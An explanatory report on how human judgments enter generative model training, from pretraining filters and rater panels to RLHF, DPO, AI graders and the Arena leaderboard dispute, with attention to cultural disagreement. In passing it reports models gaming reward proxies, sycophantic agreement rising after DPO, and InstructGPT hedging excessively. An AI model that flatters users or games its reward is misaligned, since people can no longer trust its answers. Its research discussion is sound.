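# Human feedback in generative model training and the aggregation of cultural perspectives

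## What is human feedback, and why does it matter whose it is?

In machine learning, human feedback is any human judgment that developers use to train, select or evaluate a model. It includes example answers, comparisons between outputs, ratings, written principles and the reactions of ordinary users. This report is about feedback for generative models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from a large body of text, images or sound and produce new material of the same kind. Chatbots run on language models, which are generative models of text.

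People disagree about what a chatbot should say. A company that trains one model for a worldwide public ends up with one set of trained behaviours, so it has to handle that disagreement somehow, even if nobody at the company decides how.

### How a language model learns from people

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one and adds it to the text. It learns to do this in **pretraining**, when an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web.

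Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some stray facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training of the kinds described below, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

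**Fine-tuning** is that further training, which adapts a base model to a purpose using far less data. Developers usually begin by showing the model prompts (the messages a user might type) paired with good answers, and the model learns to reply in the same form, again by predicting the next token. This works only when someone can write a good answer. For many requests, nobody can say in advance what makes an answer good, though almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, attribute the turn towards learned evaluation to this difference between specifying a good answer and recognising the better one.

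Developers ask people, called raters, to compare a model's responses. A rater sees a prompt with two or more candidate responses and chooses one. Each record that a rater preferred one response to another is a preference comparison. Developers use a large collection of these comparisons to train a **reward model**, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for the kind of response that raters tended to choose. The reward model is useful because it can score responses that no human has read.

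**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) uses those scores to train the language model. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The standard version also penalises the language model for drifting too far from where it started. Because the score is only a proxy for what people want, optimising hard for it tends to produce responses that score well without being any better.

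**Direct preference optimization**, or DPO, drops the reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, making the one the rater chose more probable relative to the one the rater rejected. The reason for dropping the reward model, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that a reliable one is hard to train and a poor one damages everything that depends on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that it performs about as well as existing RLHF algorithms or better, with much less tuning. DPO learns from the same comparisons as RLHF, so removing the reward model does not remove the disagreement among the people who made them.

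Each method is only part of modern training. Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of a longer process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. When a program can check an answer, there is no need to ask people for their opinions of it. Preferences matter most for things a program can't check, such as tone, tact, emphasis and what to say to someone in distress. People brought up differently are likely to disagree about these.

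### Two replies to a grieving user

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the Meta paper that introduced Community Alignment, a large set of preference comparisons, gives a simple example. A user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group of users prefers a reply that affirms their spiritual beliefs, such as "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength". Another group prefers a secular reply, such as "Remember that healing takes time". The example is an illustration, not a measured result, but the paper's survey of 15,000 people in five countries found that people within each country differed widely on a related dimension, secular versus traditional values.

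Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies, and 60 choose the secular one while 40 choose the one that draws on faith. A developer then has to decide how to interpret the preference of those 40 raters.

Raters in the minority might be mistaken. On this view, one response is better, but each rater judges quality imperfectly and some choose the worse one. This is the right view for many prompts. If 100 raters compare two answers to the question about the president in 2006 and five choose the one that names Bill Clinton, those five are wrong, and a developer loses nothing by outvoting them. Adding raters makes the majority more reliable. If each rater independently picks the better response with probability 0.6, a majority of 101 raters will pick it about 98% of the time, and a larger panel will do better still.

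Or the 40 might want something different from a reply. In that case, there is no right answer for the raters to find, and a larger panel would only measure the split more precisely. If the developer asked 1,000 people from the same population, about 400 would prefer the reply that the majority turned down. The majority vote still shows which reply is more popular among the people the developer happened to ask, but it doesn't measure the reply's quality.

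Halpern and colleagues argue that the usual methods treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of one shared truth. When the disagreement is genuine, fitting a reward model means combining preferences, as an election does, as well as estimating them, and it sets trade-offs between values that the training objective does not state. Pluralistic alignment takes the opposite approach. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe it as making disagreement part of what the model should learn instead of averaging it away.

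A sixty-forty split can come from careless raters when one reply is slightly better, or from careful raters when two-fifths of them want their faith acknowledged. Telling these cases apart takes information that a count lacks, such as whether the same person chooses the same way next week, whether one person's choices are consistent across many prompts, and what reasons people give.

Real data will usually contain a mixture, and some of it fits neither description well. A devout rater might choose the secular reply, even though she would want the other one for herself, because nothing in the message indicates that the user shares her faith. Her vote reflects a guess about the user's beliefs and a view of what is polite, so it would be a mistake to count it as evidence of secular values.

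Treating disagreement as a difference in values does not oblige a developer to honour every minority vote. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list among the known hazards a malicious rater who gives high marks to clearly unethical responses. Even with a theory of disagreement, someone still has to decide which differences the model should reflect.

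If the 40 are not mistaken, then who is on the panel matters a great deal. If the 100 raters were recruited mainly through churches, the split might well reverse, and the finished model would then lean the other way, even with the same two replies, training method and code. This is the central worry of González Barman and colleagues, who argue that raters' background knowledge and their social, cultural and political perspectives can significantly influence a model. In their example, raters score a system's stories for creativity, coherence and emotional impact, a reward model learns those scores, and the system comes to favour the kinds of story that these raters enjoy. Raters can also affect accuracy, because those who like short, simple answers to scientific questions can push a model towards answers that are simple and misleading.

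Their case rests on the philosophy of science rather than an experiment, so it gives stronger support to the claim that the composition of a rater panel can matter than to any claim about how much. They also point out that a balanced model does not require each rater to be balanced. Many raters with definite, opposed views may serve better than a panel of people who all try to be neutral. Whether they do depends on how their judgments are combined, since a rule that keeps only the majority's choice discards the disagreement that made the panel worth recruiting.

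### What "culture" means here

Researchers often describe differences like the one over the grieving user as cultural, but they seldom explain the word. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers on the subject and found that none explicitly defined culture. Any definition the literature does offer tends to be broad, such as the way of life that distinguishes one group of people from others.

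In practice, studies use something measurable as a proxy for culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues sort these proxies into two kinds. Demographic proxies identify the people, by country, language, religion, ethnicity, age and so on. Semantic proxies identify what those people share, such as food, etiquette, kinship terms or values. A study of one country's festivals uses both kinds. Among the 90 papers they surveyed, region and language were the most common demographic proxies, with counts of 37 and 35, and 17 papers used both. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed over 375 papers, more than half from 2025, and still found that the makers of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on established frameworks from social science.

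Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, think the problem is more fundamental than sloppy definitions. Drawing on sociolinguistics, they treat culture as something people continually produce by interacting, rather than a label attached to them. One person can occupy several cultural roles. A hospital nurse from a devout family may console a patient's relatives one way on the ward and her own cousins another way at a funeral, and both are her culture. On this account, there is no fixed answer to the question of what a Brazilian wants to hear after a bereavement.

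Training data, however, consists of tables. A developer who wants to know whether a panel of raters is lopsided has to sort the raters somehow, and each of the available labels goes wrong in its own way:

- **Country.** Borders are political. Countries contain people who want opposite replies to the same message, and, as Wu and Bodhwani note, religious, linguistic and other communities extend across borders.
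- **Language.** English serves people in the United States and in India, and speaking it says little about how either group mourns. Zhou and colleagues add that a language label usually refers to a dominant standard variety, which leaves out many of the people who speak the language.
- **Religion.** This looks like the right label for the grieving user, and it is closer than the others. But belonging to a faith is one thing, and wanting a machine to bring it up is another.
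- **Demographic group.** Members of a group differ among themselves, and the choice of categories is itself local. Adilazuarda and colleagues observe that Western debates about diversity have shaped the list, so that caste, which may matter more than race in some places, tends to be missing.

Dividing people into finer groups has limited benefit because the estimates for each group become less precise. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, the margin of error on a percentage for the whole sample is about 3 points either way. If the sample is divided by six age bands, two genders and five religions, the average group has 17 people and a margin of about 24 points. At that size, a survey can hardly distinguish a group that favours the secular reply from one that opposes it.

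Researchers in the field already know about these problems. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the stated limitations of 57 papers. Nationality was used as a proxy in 36% of the papers, and in roughly 37% the researchers conceded that their chosen proxy was too limited or too coarse. Researchers still use proxies because studying particular communities closely is slow and covers few of them.

Wu and Bodhwani sensibly suggest using the labels to define and check who is in the data, not to assume what any member of a group believes. It is reasonable to make sure that a Brazilian panel includes evangelicals, Catholics and people of no religion. But a chatbot that offered a prayer because the user's address is in Brazil would be stereotyping, even if most Brazilians on the panel had chosen the prayer.

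### From a rater's choice to a model's reply

Four choices connect the people who give feedback to the reply that the grieving user finally reads.

Developers choose whom to ask for feedback. Most of a panel of contractors in one city can prefer one of two replies, while most of a representative sample of people from five countries prefer the other.

They choose **what to show**. Models usually write the candidate responses, and if a model hardly ever produces the reply that draws on faith, raters rarely get the chance to prefer it. Zhang and colleagues built their example to make this point. A devout rater who sees two secular replies will pick one of them, so the data will record only a preference between those two, and no later step can recover the preference she couldn't express.

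Developers choose **how to settle conflicts**. A 60–40 split can become one winning label, a recorded proportion, a score, or two groups that are kept separate in training. Developers who never consider the question still make this choice, because the training software has a default rule.

They also choose **what to train the model towards**. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims that go beyond finding one broadly acceptable reply. Under Overton pluralism, the model covers the range of views people hold, so its reply would include both religious and secular comfort. Under steerable pluralism, the model follows a stated perspective, so a user who mentions her church would get a religious reply. Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers match the proportions in a population, so it might give a secular reply 60% of the time and a religious one 40% of the time. This last aim suits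 a model that predicts survey results, but when the model is consoling one person, chance would decide which kind of reply that person gets.

Each aim also needs a reference population, the people whose judgments define success, and the result can depend heavily on who they are. A hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani applies directly here. Two groups of equal size choose the secular reply 80% and 20% of the time, and a model reverses these rates, giving the first group the secular reply 20% of the time and the second group 80%. The model matches the population as a whole perfectly, since both average 50%, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

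## At which stages of training do human judgments enter?

Developers rely on human judgment at every stage of training, starting with the choice of text for pretraining. In 2022, paid contractors wrote example answers for a language model and ranked its outputs. By 2025, a developer could use other models for nearly all of that work, while people chose the sources, wrote the rules and checked the results. Each of these human decisions affects far more data than one contractor's ranking did.

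Two unusually well-documented systems show the change. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on feedback from about 40 contractors. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. Olmo 3 shows how little new human labelling a capable model can need, but not how much labelling commercial laboratories still buy, because outsiders can't count the labels behind a model if its developer releases only the finished version.

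The table compares the stages after pretraining. It uses Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Contractors answered 12,725 prompts | Other models wrote about 2.3 million answers |
| Comparisons | Contractors ranked 4 to 9 outputs for each of 33,207 prompts | A fixed rule ordered 200,000 pairs of answers |
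| Reinforcement learning | A reward model scored outputs for 31,144 prompts | Programs and AI judges scored outputs for about 100,000 prompts |

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a newer fully open model, has the same three stages in the same order.

### Choosing the text for pretraining

Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Automatic rules removed spam, adult sites, very short pages and any page that a language-identification program did not classify as English. After the team removed duplicates, 9.7 billion documents remained, too many for people to read.

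The team therefore trained a quality classifier, a small program that learns to tell examples of good text from ordinary web text and then scores every page. What counts as "good" depends on the examples, which came from four collections. ELI5 contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, WildChat contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, and UltraChat and OpenHermes-2.5 consist mostly of text written by models. A page scores highly if its wording resembles the text in these collections, and nobody rated the page itself for truth or usefulness.

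The team then sorted the pages into 24 topics, split each topic into 20 bands by score, dropped the lowest bands and repeated the highest. In one case they plotted, they removed the bottom 40% of pages and included the top 5% seven times. A woman's account of how her village buries its dead could fall in the bottom 40% because it doesn't read like a forum explanation or a chatbot's answer. Raters at later stages would have no way of knowing it was missing.

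People had even less direct say over the balance of topics, which they influenced through their choice of benchmarks. The team trained many small models on different mixtures, scored them on benchmark tasks and used the scores to predict the best mixture. That mixture had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. The finished base model was better than its predecessor at science, mathematics and code and slightly worse at general knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues attribute both changes largely to this emphasis on technical topics.

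People did work out categories by hand for one task, which was to remove academic PDFs containing private information. A name and an employer are harmless in a conference paper but sensitive in a bank statement, so human annotators helped decide which kinds of document people mean to publish. Two of Google's Gemma models then applied those categories to about 156 million PDFs, and the team removed 4.9% of them, or more than 7 million.

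Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, object that a small group usually designs such procedures on its own, even though the data come from many people. They want the public to have a say in how developers collect and select data. Olmo 3 fits their description because a research team made the choices, but the team published them, so other people can at least dispute or change them.

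### Writing example answers

For InstructGPT, OpenAI recruited contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and chose those who did well on a screening test. The contractors wrote answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on these answers, making 16 passes through the whole set.

The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts at this stage. Only 1,430 came from OpenAI's customers, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. The same small group therefore decided both what a user might ask and what a good reply would look like. The contractors' prompts contained fewer than 11,295 distinct instructions, since OpenAI sometimes built several training examples from one instruction.

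It is hard to tell how far the influence of one example answer extends, because each example adjusts parameters that the model uses for every prompt. InstructGPT, for example, could often follow instructions in French, although about 96% of its fine-tuning data was English. The examples also affect the next stage, because the model trained on them wrote most of the outputs that contractors later ranked.

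The influence of one contractor is easier to estimate. An equal split among 40 people would have meant about 320 examples each, but people rarely split such work equally. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, used demonstrations and comparisons from 56 contractors. Five of them provided about half of the data, or about a tenth each on average.

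Olmo 3's developers took the answers in its training set from other models, mainly QwQ-32B from Alibaba and DeepSeek R1. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) calls such material teacher-derived, to distinguish it from data that people annotate. People still wrote many of the prompts. The training set includes about 83,000 prompts from WildChat and 99,000 from Aya, a multilingual collection, but DeepSeek R1 wrote the replies to both sets.

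The developers used their own judgment to choose the teachers and filter their answers. They discarded incomplete reasoning, code that failed its tests and answers in which a model named another company as its maker. They also discarded answers whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". This was a cultural judgment that a few people made and applied to millions of answers, though they had a reason to check for this because both teachers come from Chinese companies. Their list of filters mentions no other country's values.

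Training a model on a teacher model's answers probably also brings in human feedback indirectly. If raters for another company preferred a certain way of consoling people, that company's model may write that way, and a model trained on its answers may do the same. Olmo 3's developers can publish every answer they used without knowing who those raters were.

### Ranking outputs

InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,207 training prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Only one contractor judged the outputs for most prompts, because paying several would have cost more.

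OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Write r(x, y) for the score that it gives to response y on prompt x. For each comparison, with a winner w and a loser l, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the rater prefers the first response. If the response the rater chose scores one point higher than the other, the predicted probability of that choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score and lowering the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point can be set anywhere. OpenAI set it so that the contractors' own example answers scored zero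 on average.

For reinforcement learning, OpenAI had InstructGPT answer the 31,144 prompts in the last set and used an algorithm called PPO to train it on the reward model's scores. The training objective was

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to the answer and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model trained only on example answers. The second term is the penalty for drifting, and β sets its strength. In the final version, OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text, which reduced the damage that this training did to other skills.

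The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors chose InstructGPT's outputs about 85% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the reward model had only memorised individual tastes. They split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on the groups used for training, so the reward model had evidently learned something that these contractors shared. But they had all come through the same hiring process, so the test provides little evidence about people unlike them. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have aligned the language model with a particular set of people, mostly contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general.

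At this stage, Olmo 3 Think's developers built preference pairs without having a person or AI judge compare the answers. For each prompt, they took one answer from Qwen 3 32B and one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. They then trained Olmo 3 on these pairs with DPO.

The method is based on the finding that training Olmo 3 to imitate more of the larger model's answers made it worse, but training it to favour those answers over much poorer ones improved it. The 32-billion-parameter version's score rose from 69.1 to 78.6 on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares chat replies, but fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

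The assumption that the larger model's answer is better will usually hold for mathematics. In the grieving user's case, it means that the larger model's reply is marked as preferred, whatever kind of comfort it offers. If the larger model offers secular comfort and the smaller one mentions faith, the data records a preference for secular comfort that nobody expressed.

Preferences of this sort can have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement, or going along with what the user says, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after DPO. The increase persisted through reinforcement learning. The developers had mixed 125,000 large-model, small-model pairs with 125,000 judged by a GPT model and 10,000 from longer conversations. (*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe,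 gives a total of 150,000, so the counts may refer to different versions of the mix.) Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the large-model, small-model pairs alone. Critics often blame sycophancy on human raters, but here it increased without them.

### Writing the rules that a grader applies

Written instructions mattered even when people did the ranking. OpenAI's researchers wrote guidelines for the contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They told the contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

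A single instruction to contractors could affect thousands of rankings, and one may have had a visible effect on InstructGPT. The researchers asked contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the model sometimes hedged excessively. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that contractors rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned this preference, but they did not test the explanation by changing the instruction.

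With an AI grader, developers give the written rules to a model, which produces the verdicts, so a researcher who writes a principle can influence more comparisons than any contractor could label. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found an early case of AI grading in Constitutional AI, where people wrote a list of principles and a model applied them during training. They also found at least 13 papers whose authors supplied some of the human input themselves, for example by writing principles, prompts or test scenarios.

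An AI grader can also remove disagreement that human raters would have recorded. Suppose a rubric says to comfort the grieving user without assuming any religious belief. Human raters would interpret this differently, and some would still choose the reply that draws on faith. A perfectly consistent grader would choose the secular reply every time, so the 60–40 split from the earlier example would become 100–0 in the training data.

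Developers can also use written norms to add a perspective. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) builds about 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs from such norms and mixes them into an existing training set for an Arabic–English model. It trains one version without the new data, one with only the new example answers, and one with both the answers and the pairs, so that the effects of the two kinds of data can be separated.

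On tasks with checkable results, a fixed rule replaces the reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Olmo 3, one program compares a mathematical answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0, and another runs code against test cases. A third kind checks whether a response follows precise instructions, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs. For open-ended chat, which these programs cannot check, the developers used a language model as the judge.

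The learning algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt. If two out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each correct answer a score of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the developers discard the group because it contains nothing to learn from. They also dropped InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model, and report that this did not destabilise training.

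People still decide what to reward when they select the problems, accept the reference answers and choose how much of the training to devote to tasks with definite answers. When Olmo 3's developers extended this training from 750 steps to 2,300, the 32-billion-parameter model gained about 20 points on IFBench, another test of following instructions, but lost 5 on AlpacaEval. Better results on tasks that a program can check therefore don't guarantee better conversation.

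Human judgment also enters through the tests that researchers use to evaluate AI graders. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists where several of these tests get their correct answers. HelpSteer3 uses a majority vote of human raters, WQ-LMArena uses one person's choice, and LitBench uses upvotes. On a test scored by majority vote, a grader that agrees with a 40% minority of raters is marked wrong. Developers who choose graders by their scores on such a test will favour the majority's taste, even if no human labels any of the training data.

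Finally, people judge outputs when choosing between versions of a model. Ettinger and colleagues trained several candidate versions of Olmo 3 at both the stage that uses example answers and the stage that uses preference pairs, and put a set of informal "vibe-test" questions to each version. Their impressions helped decide which version went on to the next stage, but were not used to label training examples.

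### Turning attacks into training data

In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people try to make a model misbehave. When a prompt succeeds, developers can pair it with a better reply, such as a refusal, and add the pair to the example answers. They can also use the model's bad reply as the rejected option in a preference comparison.

Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, only suggested that contractors could search for the model's worst behaviour, label it and add it to the data. They thought the same approach might reduce the model's hedging and its tendency to accept false premises. Researchers had already collected adversarial examples for several of the papers Kirk and colleagues reviewed.

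By the time of Olmo 3, safety prompts were a routine part of the training data. Three safety collections supplied roughly 90,000 of the example prompts for the smaller Think model, about 4% of the total, and about 6% of the preference pairs. One of them, WildJailbreak, consists of prompts for training models to resist attempts to get them to break their rules. A person who finds a new kind of attack can affect the model well beyond one conversation, especially if other people or models write variations on it.

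Other models again wrote the replies. DeepSeek R1 answered the safety prompts in the example set, and in the preference pairs the larger Qwen model's answer still won by rule. Ettinger and colleagues describe filtering the winning answers for topic and for mentions of other developers, but they describe no filter for safety. The people who assembled the collections decided which requests were worth worrying about, but a model's output largely determined what counted as a good response. Cultures differ on both questions, since a joke about religion may be an ordinary request in one country and a serious offence in another.

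### Image models

Human judgment enters the training of image generators at much the same stages as it does for text models. Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise that an algorithm has added to pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt.

Human judgments can enter as early as the filtering of pretraining pictures. Developers train a small model on people's ratings of how attractive pictures look, use it to score every picture in a collection, and keep those above a cut-off. The few people who gave the ratings influence which of millions of pictures the generator learns from. Their tastes in colour, composition and faces can pass into the generator before anyone compares its outputs.

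Developers can then train on raters' choices between two pictures for the same prompt, using a reward model or DPO. DPO has to be adapted for diffusion models because the probability they give a finished picture is hard to calculate. Diffusion-DPO instead uses how well the model removes noise from each picture, and trains it to improve on its starting performance more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one. Liu, Shao and colleagues report in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied this method to their large base models. Liu and colleagues call the step pivotal to the system's results, although its architecture was also new. They also describe using AI models as annotators to save money, as is done for text.

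*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows how much information can be lost before an image reward model is trained. The researchers used about 5,000 generated images, each rated by nine people. The raters scored how satisfied they were with an image for a particular purpose, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide. The researchers then averaged the ratings into one score per image and trained a reward model on those scores. They point out that someone might want a realistic owl on a slide but a less realistic one on a T-shirt. After averaging, an image that is perfect for one purpose and useless for another can get the same score as an image that is mediocre for both.

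More detailed feedback did not help in the main experiment. Reward models that first predicted up to 12 separate qualities, such as brightness or whether the objects matched the prompt, agreed less well with people's overall ratings than a model trained directly on those ratings. This is weak evidence against detailed human feedback, because AI models supplied the scores for the separate qualities. In an artificial test where the researchers knew which qualities determined the preference, the detailed scores did help.

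## How do people judge finished models, and how do their verdicts return to training?

People keep judging a model after its training ends. Their verdicts help a company choose which version to release, and many then become training data for the next version.

On public leaderboards, anyone can compare two anonymous models and vote for one. Some evaluators instead pay a demographically balanced sample of people to make similar comparisons. In rubric grading, an expert lists what a good answer must contain and marks each response against the list. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might award five points for advice to call an ambulance and deduct three for a confident diagnosis. The expert's idea of a good answer therefore applies to every response, instead of each voter's own. Safety reviewers use red teaming to check whether a model is fit to release.

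### From votes to a leaderboard score

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor picks the better reply or declares a tie.

According to its *FAQ*, Arena ranks models using the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula as in InstructGPT's reward model. A program looks for the ratings that best predict all the votes. Ranking by average win rate instead would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents.

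Suppose model A beats model B in 75% of their contests, and B beats C in 75% of theirs. Both win rates are odds of 3 to 1, so the predicted odds of A beating C are 9 to 1, a 90% chance, even if A and C have never been compared. On Arena's scale, which resembles chess ratings, a 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of 191 points. If B has 1,000 points, A has 1,191 and C has 809. Small gaps mean little, since a model with a 17-point lead should win only about 52% of votes.

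The ranking also depends on who votes. Suppose one model consoles people in secular terms and another draws on faith. Secular voters choose the first model 80% of the time, and devout voters choose it 30% of the time. If 70% of the voters are secular, the first model wins 65% of the votes and leads by 108 points. If only 30% are secular, it wins 45% and trails by 35.

Arena (2026) states in its leaderboard policy, updated in April, that its scores are unbiased however often each model appears, because the calculation reweights the votes. This corrects for how models are paired, but not for who votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports substantial differences between groups in Arena's data, including cases where two groups prefer different models from the same pair.

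The choice of prompts also affects the rankings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into side-by-side comparisons partway through. These chats brought longer, harder prompts and more coding, but also two new biases. Voters favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its calculation. Visitors can also view separate expert and occupational rankings, which are useful to people whose needs differ from the average voter's.

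### The dispute over private testing

A high rank is good publicity, so companies have a reason to aim for what Arena's voters like. In April 2025, Arena criticised Meta for not making clear that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an analysis of 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their main complaint was that a few companies could test many unreleased versions and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

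Every score includes some luck, so a company that publishes the best of several scores tends to publish one inflated by luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because a company would benefit from that noise by choosing the higher score.

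The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage of the paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not any real advantage from choosing the version that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers choosing that version a good thing, and it is good for users who resemble those voters.

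The second complaint concerned data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the leaderboard and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Arena countered that open models made up 40.9%. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, and including those models raises the 29.7% to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

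Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on such data helps. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena-style prompts, but it did not measure how many human votes the model would gain.

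Arena has since changed some of its rules. It marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. In September 2025, LMArena, as the site was then known, still showed high-scoring models more often. By April 2026, it usually gave public models equal exposure, with exceptions for new and leading ones. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score, but it still sends the results of private tests only to the company concerned. It also gives companies the conversations from these tests as training material to help them improve their models.

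### Asking a balanced sample

Arena's voters are self-selected, but Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, selected participants by demographic group for a study called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The study covered 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group.

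Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each to two anonymous models at once. Afterward, the participant chose a winner or a tie on four qualities, such as communication style, and then overall.

The researchers estimated a general rating for each model, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. This helped them tell whether a young Democrat's choices had more to do with age or with party. They then weighted the adjustments by census figures. Because the adjustments are added together, the method would miss a preference found only in one combination of traits, such as among older Hispanic Republicans.

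Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Rankings differed by group, most of all by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

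Ranks probably make these differences look larger than they are. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a few votes could move one of them several places. The small effect of ethnicity is weak evidence about the effect of culture worldwide, because everyone in the sample lived in one of two rich, mostly English-speaking countries.

Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Most conversations were requests for information, and a question about football gives a model few chances to do harm. To compare models on safety, evaluators need prompts that test it.

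### Feedback after release, and the GPT-4o episode

Once a model is in use, its developer can collect reactions from far more people than it could hire. The simplest reaction is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which rates a single response and so, unlike a preference comparison, does not show what the user would have liked better.

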